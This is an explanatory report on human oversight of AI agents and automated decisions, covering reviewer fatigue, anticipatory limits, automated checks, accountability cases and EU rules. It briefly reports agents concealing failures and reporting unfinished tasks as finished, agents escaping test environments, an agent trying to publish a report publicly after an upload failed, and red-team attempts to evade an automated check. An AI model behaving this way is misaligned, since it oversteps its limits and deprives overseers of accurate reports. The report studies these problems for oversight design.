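Google now relies on this kind of review for most of its new code. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that AI generated 75% of that code in April 2026, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn. The share may be lower elsewhere. In a survey by Sonar, a software company, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

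A reviewer's approval means less if there is too much code to read. Suppose a reviewer used to need half an hour to read an engineer's daily output, and the engineer now produces 20 times as much with agents. At the same speed, the reviewer would need ten hours, which is longer than a working day.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that some parts of AI research and development are becoming automated "but humans remain involved". However, people can be involved without reviewing the work. For example, someone can direct a code change with one sentence of instructions and never read the code.

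### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues summarise their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". The user of an agent has to pursue her own goal while supervising the agent. The agent produces more than she can follow, so she starts to approve its requests out of habit. She also does less of the underlying work herself, which gradually makes her less able to spot mistakes. This part of the argument is Bainbridge's, applied to AI agents instead of industrial plants.

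Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Companies train and evaluate AI systems partly on users' reactions. If tired users approve anything that sounds confident, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make later users even less careful. An agent that could predict which parts of its work people don't inspect might even learn to confine its failures to those parts.

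The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about fatigue within a session. Lasting loss of skill is less certain, as the colonoscopy studies showed. Mitchell and colleagues infer the possibility of the feedback loop from other findings, such as that users prefer flattering chatbots and that some agents conceal failures.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that adapting to agents differs from adapting to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. Experienced Claude Code users seem to have adapted by approving less and interrupting more, but this does not show that they catch more errors.

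### Setting the limits first

In *anticipatory oversight*, people do much of the judging before the agent starts. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) develop the idea in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* with the example of a research leader whose agent answers her messages and schedules her meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. She loses most of the benefit of having an agent if she approves each item, but finds problems too late if she only checks overall patterns from time to time.

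The supervisor writes down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should take into account, and when it must hand a decision back. The agent works within those limits. Afterwards, the supervisor reads the record of what it did and revises the limits.

Suppose an academic's AI agent declines some meetings each day, each for a sensible reason, such as a clash with an earlier booking. Over a week, most of the people it turns down are her students, because they tend to ask at short notice. If she had reviewed the refusals one by one, she would probably have approved them all. Reading the week's record, she realises that she cares more about supervising students than her instructions indicated, and she changes them.

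This is an advantage, but by then the students have lost their meetings. The agent might also have sent an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, and she can't get it back. Revising limits with experience therefore works best for mistakes that someone can correct, and the limits that guard against irreversible mistakes have to be right the first time.

Carefully chosen limits on an agent can still fail. The person setting them may leave something out, the software may not turn her words into working restrictions, the agent may not keep to them, or she may never read the record of what it did. In 2026, several leading AI companies disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' real systems, so even specialists can't assume that limits set beforehand will hold.

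Written instructions are the weakest way to limit an agent. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said that an agent sometimes followed instructions and sometimes went off on a tangent. It is safer to isolate an agent's tools so that it can't reach anything dangerous, but then someone has to configure each new capability. People also loosen limits that get in their way. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of those rules would in practice allow almost anything.

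Baum and colleagues accept that written limits and regular inspections can become a formality that creates an illusion of control. They also cite tests in which agents reported unfinished tasks as finished. They conclude that an organisation should postpone using a high-risk agent if it can't make anticipatory oversight work. Their account covers one person supervising one or more agents. An employer whose managers share several agents, or whose agents negotiate with one another, would need a more elaborate arrangement.

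### Can tests and other AI systems do the checking?

Another answer is that people don't need to check an agent's steps if they check its results, with help from automated tests and other AI systems. Software engineering offers good evidence for this. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes leaving an agent to speed up a Google program for 11 hours. The program had nearly 17,000 automated tests, and nobody had to approve anything overnight. Google released two of the agent's changes and rejected four in human review before they reached users.

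One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. The tests would then have to cover everything people want from the program. Researchers have found code that passes its tests but doesn't work, and an agent that writes both the code and the tests can build the same misunderstanding into each. Many other jobs have no such test. In hiring, for example, software can confirm that every applicant got a reply, but not that the right applicants got interviews.

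AI systems that check other AI systems have done better than people at spotting dangerous commands. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89.0%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that the check missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%. The automated check alone would let through two or three of the 22 dangerous requests in the earlier example.

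Anthropic sells both the agent and the check, and it benefits when users let the agent run for longer. But the gap is so large that a less favourable test would probably still find one. The check still makes mistakes. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with cases designed to get past it. The check missed 12% of these cases before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards.

These results are a strong argument against asking people to approve every action. Mitchell and colleagues don't defend that practice, and they also recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement. But their worry applies to the person who has to notice when an automated check is wrong, because that person will get even less practice. A second AI system may also share the first one's blind spots. One developer gave the same request to two agents and trusted the answer more if they agreed,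 but agreement is weak evidence if both learned from similar data.

The case for setting limits beforehand is stronger, because an automated check needs limits to enforce. When an upload failed inside Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, and the check stopped it. A check can recognise a leak like that if it has rules about which information is confidential and where it may go. It would not have saved the students' meetings, because nobody had specified that they mattered.

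Someone therefore still has to read the records, which can be tedious. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month study of eight university tutors who reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors disliked the repetition and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more stimulating, but they still doubted whether their work had any effect. The lecturer had used their comments to update the assistant only once.

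Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. The recruiter could let the hiring agent sort applications and draft emails without asking, but have it hold every rejection for a day before sending it. She could then read a sample of the rejections and correct mistakes while they are still reversible.

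## Who answers for the harm when a supervised system goes wrong?

Suppose the hiring agent holds its rejections for a day and the recruiter reads a sample, but the sample misses a well-qualified carer. The agent sends the rejection, and the applicant wants to know who is to blame. The provider, the employer and the recruiter can each blame the other two, because the provider built a model that marks down career gaps, the employer bought it without testing for that, and the recruiter let the rejection go out.

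### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a boss, which can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European government, but the definition also fits employers. Each part can fail when several parties share a decision:

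| Part | How it can fail in hiring |
|---|---|
| Actor | The provider, the employer and the reviewer each made only part of the decision |
| Forum | The applicant doesn't know that software ranked her, so she never complains to anyone |
| Explanation | The reviewer can't explain the score, and the provider calls the model a trade secret |
| Questions and judgement | The employer kept no record of what the reviewer saw |
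| Consequences | The reviewer loses her job, while nobody who could fix the model loses anything |

Openness alone is not accountability in this sense. An employer could publish its software's error rates and still answer to no one, because no particular body has to examine them. Bovens argues that the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, or formal, such as a fine under data protection law.

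When many people contribute to a decision, outsiders struggle to work out who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways for a forum to deal with it. It can hold to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, any member it chooses, or each individual in proportion to what she did. He finds the last option fairest, but it requires the most knowledge of what happened inside the organisation. A rejected applicant will usually do better to pursue the organisation, since she needn't find out which employee chose the settings. But with hiring software there are two organisations, and each may say that the other made the decision.

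### Is anyone responsible at all?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm a machine causes. We normally hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. A machine that learns from experience can develop behaviour that its manufacturer did not write and its operator cannot predict. It would then be unfair to blame either of them, and there is nobody else to blame.

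In *AI and Responsibility: No Gap, but Abundance*, Maximilian Kiener argues instead that many people are responsible for the harm an AI system does, and that the difficulty is how to deal with so many of them. One reason is that a person can be responsible without being at fault. Baum and colleagues, who include Kiener, defend *strict moral answerability*, the view that a person who sets up an AI agent owes an explanation for what it does even if she did nothing wrong, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The academic whose agent turned away her students would owe them an explanation even if she could not have foreseen the pattern.

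Suppose a hiring model marks applicants down for using a certain typeface. Nobody intended or foresaw this, but the provider knew that models can pick up meaningless patterns, and the employer could have tested for them. Matthias could reply that this makes them responsible for taking a risk, and that they are not to blame even for that if they tested as carefully as anyone reasonably could. This seems right about blame, but the applicant may still be owed something. The law has long made some manufacturers pay for defective products without proof of carelessness. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. A practical weakness of Kiener's is that an abundance of responsible people does little for the applicant if each refers her to the next.

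### Why the nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, even if the operator had little control. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. US accident investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her and never predicted her path correctly. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The remaining operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors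 found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, so the operator was not simply a scapegoat. But they also faulted Uber for doing too little about complacency, which psychologists had been warning about since before Vasquez's job existed. Only Vasquez got a criminal record, though Uber did reach a settlement with Herzberg's family.

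Experiments suggest that the public would often blame people in the same way. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues described fatal crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. When only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, but when both had, participants blamed the machine less.

Overruling a system can also make a person look worse. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. Doctors who accepted an AI's recommendation of standard care faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it, but rejecting a recommendation of unusual care gave no similar protection. Doctors apparently have some reason to fear blame for a mistaken override, at least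 when the system's advice is conventional. However, reading a short scenario online is much less demanding than sitting on a jury.

*Don't blame me* examined how responsible reviewers feel when software limits their options. Its 274 participants watched a simulated delivery drone get into ten critical situations and had seven seconds to choose what it should do in each. Depending on the participant, the software left six, four, two or one of the options, always including the best. In the last situation, every option led to a crash. Participants with one option felt less responsible than the others, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

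Part of that difference may arise because people with a single option made fewer mistakes in the first nine rounds, so they had less to feel responsible for when they answered the questions. Still, the result should worry anyone who designs a reviewer's screen. If two options are enough to make someone feel responsible, an employer could offer a reviewer one sensible option and one useless one, and she might accept the blame for a decision she never really made. The study also warns against such pseudo-choices.

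### Horizon: convicted on the software's word

From 1999 the British Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon, now run by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of these branches, and the Post Office made them repay any shortfall between Horizon's figures and the cash they held. Bugs caused Horizon to show shortfalls that did not exist. Subpostmasters could not inspect the underlying data, and at the end of each accounting period they had to accept the figures to keep trading.

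Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, rang the helpline about a shortfall of roughly £2,000 and watched it double as she followed its instructions. The Post Office eventually charged her with stealing about £36,000. To avoid prison, she pleaded guilty to false accounting, and the Post Office dropped the theft charge.

The Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and, in most cases, the prosecutor. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, and only the Post Office and Fujitsu had that evidence. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that its expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had known about bugs and failed to disclose them in court. Most of the people convicted in its prosecutions did not learn of this for years.

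Led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, 555 claimants finally forced the evidence to be made public. In 2019 the High Court found that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

The official inquiry, led by the retired judge Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found that about 1,000 people had been convicted and that at least 13 may have killed themselves as a result. Williams concluded that senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors, while the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

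In Bovens's terms, the courts were holding the wrong actor to account. Subpostmasters had to explain figures that only Fujitsu could explain, and faced prison if they failed. People who understood the faults worked for the two organisations that relied on the software, so there was no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes.

### Robodebt: the check that disappeared

Australia pays unemployment and other benefits each fortnight, based on what people earned in that fortnight. When tax records suggested that someone had under-reported their income, a government officer used to investigate and could ask the employer for the actual figures. A scheme that began in 2015, later known as Robodebt, largely removed that step. If the person didn't supply payslips, which could be years old, the system divided their annual income evenly between fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

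Suppose she earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The calculation averaged her A$26,000 over the whole year, so it treated her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she was on benefits, and she was told to pay money back.

A royal commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes reported on the scheme in July 2023. It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that this use of averages was inconsistent with the law. The proposal sent to cabinet did not mention averaging. Early in 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior managers that the system was raising false debts. In March that year a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department carried on and did not appeal. An appeal would have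 produced a public ruling. In 2018 an outside law firm sent draft advice that the practice was unlawful, and the department left it as a draft.

The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. The court later said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Holmes called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal".

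People no longer had someone with a duty to find out what they had really earned. Putting the officers back would not have been enough to fix this, because an officer with orders to approve the average would have produced the same debts. Officers had sometimes used averages before 2015. Individual officials faced few consequences. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct 97 times, but it had no power to punish those who had already left.

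### Do these cases tell us anything about AI?

Neither Horizon nor Robodebt used machine learning. Horizon kept accounts, and Robodebt matched records and divided annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income. A competent person with access could have explained exactly what either system did, so they are poor evidence for Matthias's claim that learning machines create a special responsibility gap.

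Both cases are good evidence of how organisations behave when software produces answers that suit them. Each organisation treated the output as proof, left the person with the least information to disprove it, and had its own reasons to ignore warnings. None of that depends on how the software works. Machine learning could make it worse, because a provider may be unable to explain an output. Errors may also be harder to prove, because an applicant who gets a low score has no check comparable to a subpostmaster counting the money in the till.

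### Can the vendor be liable?

People who sue over a hiring decision have usually sued the employer, but Derek Mobley sued Workday, the software company whose platform many large employers use for hiring. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform and that every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied.

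American discrimination law covers employers, employment agencies and the "agents" of employers. According to the law firm Proskauer, the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, and he then added the claim that Workday was the employers' agent. The court let that claim go ahead in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

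The judge, Rita Lin, reasoned that rejecting applicants is traditionally an employer's job, so a company that takes over this job acts as the employer's agent, whether it uses people or software. A company that sells spreadsheets is not an agent, even if an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out applicants over 40, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire.

Lin also put a hypothetical case to Workday. A vendor sells a tool that it knows will screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, and doesn't tell the employers who buy it. The employers can't be liable for intentional discrimination, because they don't know about it. Unless the vendor counts as their agent, it seems nobody is liable. The law, rather than the technology, creates this responsibility gap, and a court can close it by interpreting the law differently.

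At that stage the court had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true. It dismissed his claim that Workday intended to discriminate, which left *disparate impact*, the claim that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The case has since grown:

- In May 2025 the court let other applicants over 40 join the age claim. Workday had argued that its software can't reject anyone without the employer's participation, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, explains that the court needed only an allegation that Workday took part in a practice with a discriminatory effect. Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights.
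- In June 2026 Lin allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as employment gaps. She also held that California law can protect applicants elsewhere, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports.
- In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes of applicants.

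Workday denies the allegations and opposed the request on November 10. It also asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that recruiters make the decisions, that each customer chooses whether to switch on the AI features, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that the AI ever scored them. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

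The comparison between employers is a serious point about causation, but most job applications are rejected. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that the plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's platform handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about eight per 100 applications. Most people will therefore report failure at both kinds of employer, even if the software makes things worse at one. For the same reason, Mobley's 100 rejections prove little alone. If each application has a 1% chance of an offer, and the applications are independent, 37% of people who apply 100 times will get no offers (0.99¹⁰⁰). Better evidence would compare success rates by age and race with the features on and off.

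Workday is also right that it shouldn't answer for applications its AI never processed. But an applicant can't see which features an employer has switched on, so she needs records from both Workday and the employer to find out whether she has a case.

If the agent theory succeeds, the vendor will have a reason to change the model, and it can do so for all its customers at once. Bot Mutiny puts the number of customers at more than 11,500 organisations. Employers would remain liable for their own decisions, including how they configure the software.

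### Who holds the evidence?

A good log would settle many of these disputes. For each application, it would record the model version, the facts the model used, the score, what the reviewer saw and what she did. A tribunal could then tell whether the harm came from a bad model, a bad setting or a reviewer who ignored a warning.

Logs make an organisation accountable only if someone else can obtain them. Fujitsu kept detailed transaction records and a list of known errors for Horizon, but the Post Office often prosecuted people without obtaining the records, and it resisted giving the list to the claimants who sued it. In August 2013 Clarke, the barrister, advised the Post Office not to destroy evidence, after hearing of an instruction to shred the minutes of meetings about Horizon's problems.

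Incident reports can reveal patterns that no single log shows. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise unintentional violations that they report promptly. Pilots report honestly because they are spared some of the consequences that Bovens's definition of accountability requires, so the system is better suited to learning from mistakes than to providing justice for someone who has been harmed. The public AI Incident Database draws heavily on news coverage, so it misses failures that no journalist hears about. An employer could offer its reviewers the same protections as the pilots, since they may otherwise keep quiet about errors they let through.

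*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020) sets out a process for internal audits, in which a company's own auditors examine a system throughout its development and document each stage. These auditors can see data and design decisions that outsiders can't, and can find and report problems before release. But their employer decides what they examine and who reads the results.

The Post Office shows how badly this can go. In 2010 a manager, Rod Ismay, wrote an internal report listing reasons to trust its Horizon system. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any independent review in court, and would have to stop all the prosecutions if it seemed to doubt Horizon. The Post Office later hired outside accountants, Second Sight, who reported problems in 2013. It ended their contract in 2015, shortly before they were due to release another report.

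New York City requires outside auditors for some hiring tools. They are less exposed to this pressure, though they too may depend on the audited company for their fee and data. Workday says it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, according to a Reuters report that Claims Journal republished. According to Workday's filing, the plaintiffs' expert has not been able to check this for age because the plaintiffs' data do not include applicants' ages.

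## What do European and international rules require of employers?

Derek Mobley has to prove that Workday's software discriminates, but a rejected applicant in the EU can first ask whether any person decided to reject her. Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted important decisions that software makes alone. The EU AI Act adds duties to oversee the software, but the ones that matter most to employers don't apply until December 2027.

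### When is a decision automated?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right applies even if the software does not use AI. For example, it would cover a simple rule that dismissed a warehouse worker after six warnings if no person was meaningfully involved.

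The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), treats Article 22 as a ban in principle that applies even if the person affected never invokes it. An employer may still automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An employer that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Consent is rarely valid in hiring, because an applicant who wants the job can't freely refuse. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities accepts that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist. It's less clear that an employer with 2,000 could use the contract exception.

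The court was ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it explained its methods only in broad terms, called the details a trade secret and said that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would owe her no explanation because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how the score worked.

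The CJEU closed the gap by holding that SCHUFA's calculation of the score was itself an automated decision, because lenders drew strongly on it. According to the German court, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. It therefore didn't matter that someone at the bank had formally made the final decision.

The same reasoning could apply to hiring. If a recruiter reads only the top 100 of 2,000 applications, the ranking has in effect rejected the other 1,900, even if a person sends the rejection emails. But when an employer doesn't almost always follow a score, courts still have to work out how strongly it must draw on the score for this reasoning to apply. Frequent agreement between a recruiter and the score doesn't prove that she relied on it, since she may have reached the same answers independently, though her employer would need records to show this.

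### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Uber argued that people had decided to deactivate four drivers' accounts for fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, software looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Uber's protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's information.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that three of the four decisions were fully automated. A lower court had accepted the team's reviews, but the appeal court found they were not much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers. Uber hadn't explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that the company had contacted these three drivers. The fourth driver had an interview before losing their account, which was enough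 to make human involvement plausible.

In practice, then, a company has to show what its reviewers contributed, and a written protocol is not enough. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, another summary of the judgment, notes that there were no examples or figures for cases in which the Kraków-based team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and based its decision on that conversation.

However, an interview is imperfect evidence of meaningful oversight. A company could interview every driver for five minutes and still deactivate them all, and a careful analyst might clear a driver using trip records alone. It would be more informative to know how many drivers the team cleared after the software flagged them, and why.

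Uber was slow to give the drivers the information they had won the right to see. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine of €824.99 million on Uber. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had deactivated drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. In *Automated decisions* (2026), CNIL, the French authority that received the complaints, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention",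 so this time there was no symbolic review to assess.

The Board says Uber has stopped the violations. Uber has appealed against the fine, and told Reuters that it was disproportionate and that company policies include human reviews and ways to dispute a decision (*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, 2026). Even if the fine stands, the money goes to the state, and a driver who lost an account in 2018 will have waited at least eight years for the result.

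Italy's data protection authority has applied the same article to delivery riders. In 2021 it fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of Glovo, €2.6 million and Deliveroo €2.5 million. Both companies used riders' records to decide who got first choice of shifts, and the authority ordered them to let riders obtain human intervention and contest decisions. It fined Foodinho another €5 million in 2024, after an investigation that began when the company automatically deactivated the account of a rider who had died in a road accident during a delivery.

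The Italian cases suggest that Article 22 can cover everyday management as well as dismissal. WIE International, a foundation suing Uber in the Netherlands, now argues that the company breaches the article whenever its software sets a driver's pay for a ride or chooses which driver gets it. Each of these decisions may be worth only a few euros, but together they determine a driver's income, so it would be odd to treat them all as insignificant.

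### What must an explanation contain?

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a summary of the court's judgment, the customer can demand that the company describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, a kind of counterfactual explanation.

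Under this judgment, an employer using the hiring scorecard should have to tell the rejected applicant that the scorecard used her career gap, not only that more experience would have got her an interview.

An employer that uses a language model to reject people automatically may find it much harder to comply, because the court requires an account of what the company actually did, and the model's written reasons may not provide one. It is unclear what explanation of such a model would be good enough.

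Companies also can't refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. In 2023, the Amsterdam court had similarly required Uber and another ride company, Ola, to disclose the factors in their decisions and the relative weight of each, as Metikoš (2023) reports in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*.

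But the Amsterdam court limited this right to fully automated decisions. Metikoš criticises that reading because software can be crucial even when a person decides, and notes that the Austrian data protection authority granted a request about a partly automated decision in 2020. The narrow reading also gives companies a reason to add a reviewer, since a company avoids both the ban and the duty to explain if the reviewer's involvement is just meaningful enough to satisfy a court.

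### What does the AI Act add?

The AI Act applies even where a person takes the final decision. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include most AI used to manage or hire people. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives software that sorts CVs as an example. High-risk uses also include deciding on promotion or dismissal, monitoring and evaluating performance, and allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or traits. A provider can avoid the high-risk label if its system does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as converting CVs to a common format. This exception never covers profiling, which is the automated evaluation of things like a person's performance or reliability, so it will rarely apply to software that scores applicants or workers.

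The Act doesn't treat a program that only follows rules written by people as AI, so simple software can fall outside it. A program that issues a warning after 30 idle minutes is probably exempt, although Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply if the program dismissed someone.

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, a reviewer must be able to:

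- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system safely.

A provider can build a stop button but has much less control over automation bias. It could add a warning to the screen, although professionals in the JRC's hiring experiment followed discriminatory software just as often after a warning.

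Employers must supply the reviewers. Article 26, as quoted in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires them to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This covers information, skill and authority, three of the five things meaningful oversight needs. Time could come under "support", but the Act sets no minimum and leaves employers free to organise their own resources. It also doesn't explicitly address motive. A lenient regulator might therefore accept a reviewer who has thirty seconds for each application, and neither article specifies how many errors she has to catch.

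The employer's other duties are more concrete. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists them:

- use the system according to its instructions
- monitor how it operates and manage the data fed into it
- report risks and incidents
- tell affected workers and their representatives about it
- keep logs for at least six months.

Six months is a short time to keep logs when an applicant doesn't yet know that software ranked her. If she complains in the seventh month, the employer may have deleted this evidence, unless another law required it to keep the logs for longer.

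Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the employer. The Austrian regulator RTR's *Deployer obligations* describes the explanation as a clear and meaningful account of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a decision is based on a high-risk system's output, has legal or similarly significant effects, and has, the person believes, harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right fills much of the gap that Metikoš identified, as the table shows for a Dutch applicant who suspects discrimination.

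| How the employer rejects her | Automated under the GDPR? | Explanation under the GDPR? | Explanation under Article 86? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sends the rejection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A recruiter approves rejections in bulk | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| A recruiter reads her application and also considers the score | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |

### Why the duties start in December 2027

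Employers were due to start complying with Article 26 on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for hiring and management systems. The delay also covers Article 14 and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on that classification, so applicants probably can't use it before December 2027 either.

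The delay came partly because the technical standards weren't ready. European standards bodies are writing "harmonised standards" for high-risk systems, and a provider that follows them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025. Without them, each provider has to work out for itself what it means for people to oversee a system "effectively". Many countries had also been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the rules.

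A provider that has lawfully sold at least one copy of a system before the December 2027 deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. An employer could buy a hiring program in 2029 that has none of the oversight features in Article 14. Providers update software often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

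The amendment also weakened a duty that already applied to every employer using AI, whether or not the system was high-risk. From February 2025, employers had to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient "AI literacy". Now they only have to take measures to support its development, and need not "guarantee any specific level" of it in anyone. The amendment doesn't lower the Article 26 requirement for competent and trained reviewers, but that requirement isn't in force yet.

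### Too heavy or too weak?

Parliament approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The amendment's supporters had a reasonable case. According to the regulation, compliance was harder than expected, and the literacy duty was a particular burden on smaller firms. A company with 20 staff that buys a CV-sorting program can hardly investigate how the model works, and it could be fined for misinterpreting a term like "necessary support".

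Unions and digital rights groups opposed the wider package of changes to EU digital law. In November 2025 more than 100 organisations called it the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Unions had also wanted a separate law on algorithms at work, because the AI Act is mainly a product safety law. The Act gives workers' representatives notice of a new system but no power to refuse it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act lets countries keep or introduce rules that are more favourable to workers. German works councils can already block some monitoring software.

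Both sides have a point, because an employer can do a lot of paperwork under the Act without finding out whether its oversight works. Article 26 requires it to assign trained reviewers, keep logs and notify staff, but not to test whether the reviewers notice wrong outputs. The delay would be easier to defend if the Commission and the standards bodies used it to define such a test.

### Stricter rules for platform workers

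The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, is due to give stronger protection to people who work through platforms like Uber and Glovo. Its rules on automated systems cover self-employed people as well as employees, and simple software as well as AI.

Under the directive, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or make an equally harmful decision. A platform can't avoid this rule by getting the worker's consent, as it might under the GDPR. It also can't process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, or collect data while the worker isn't working.

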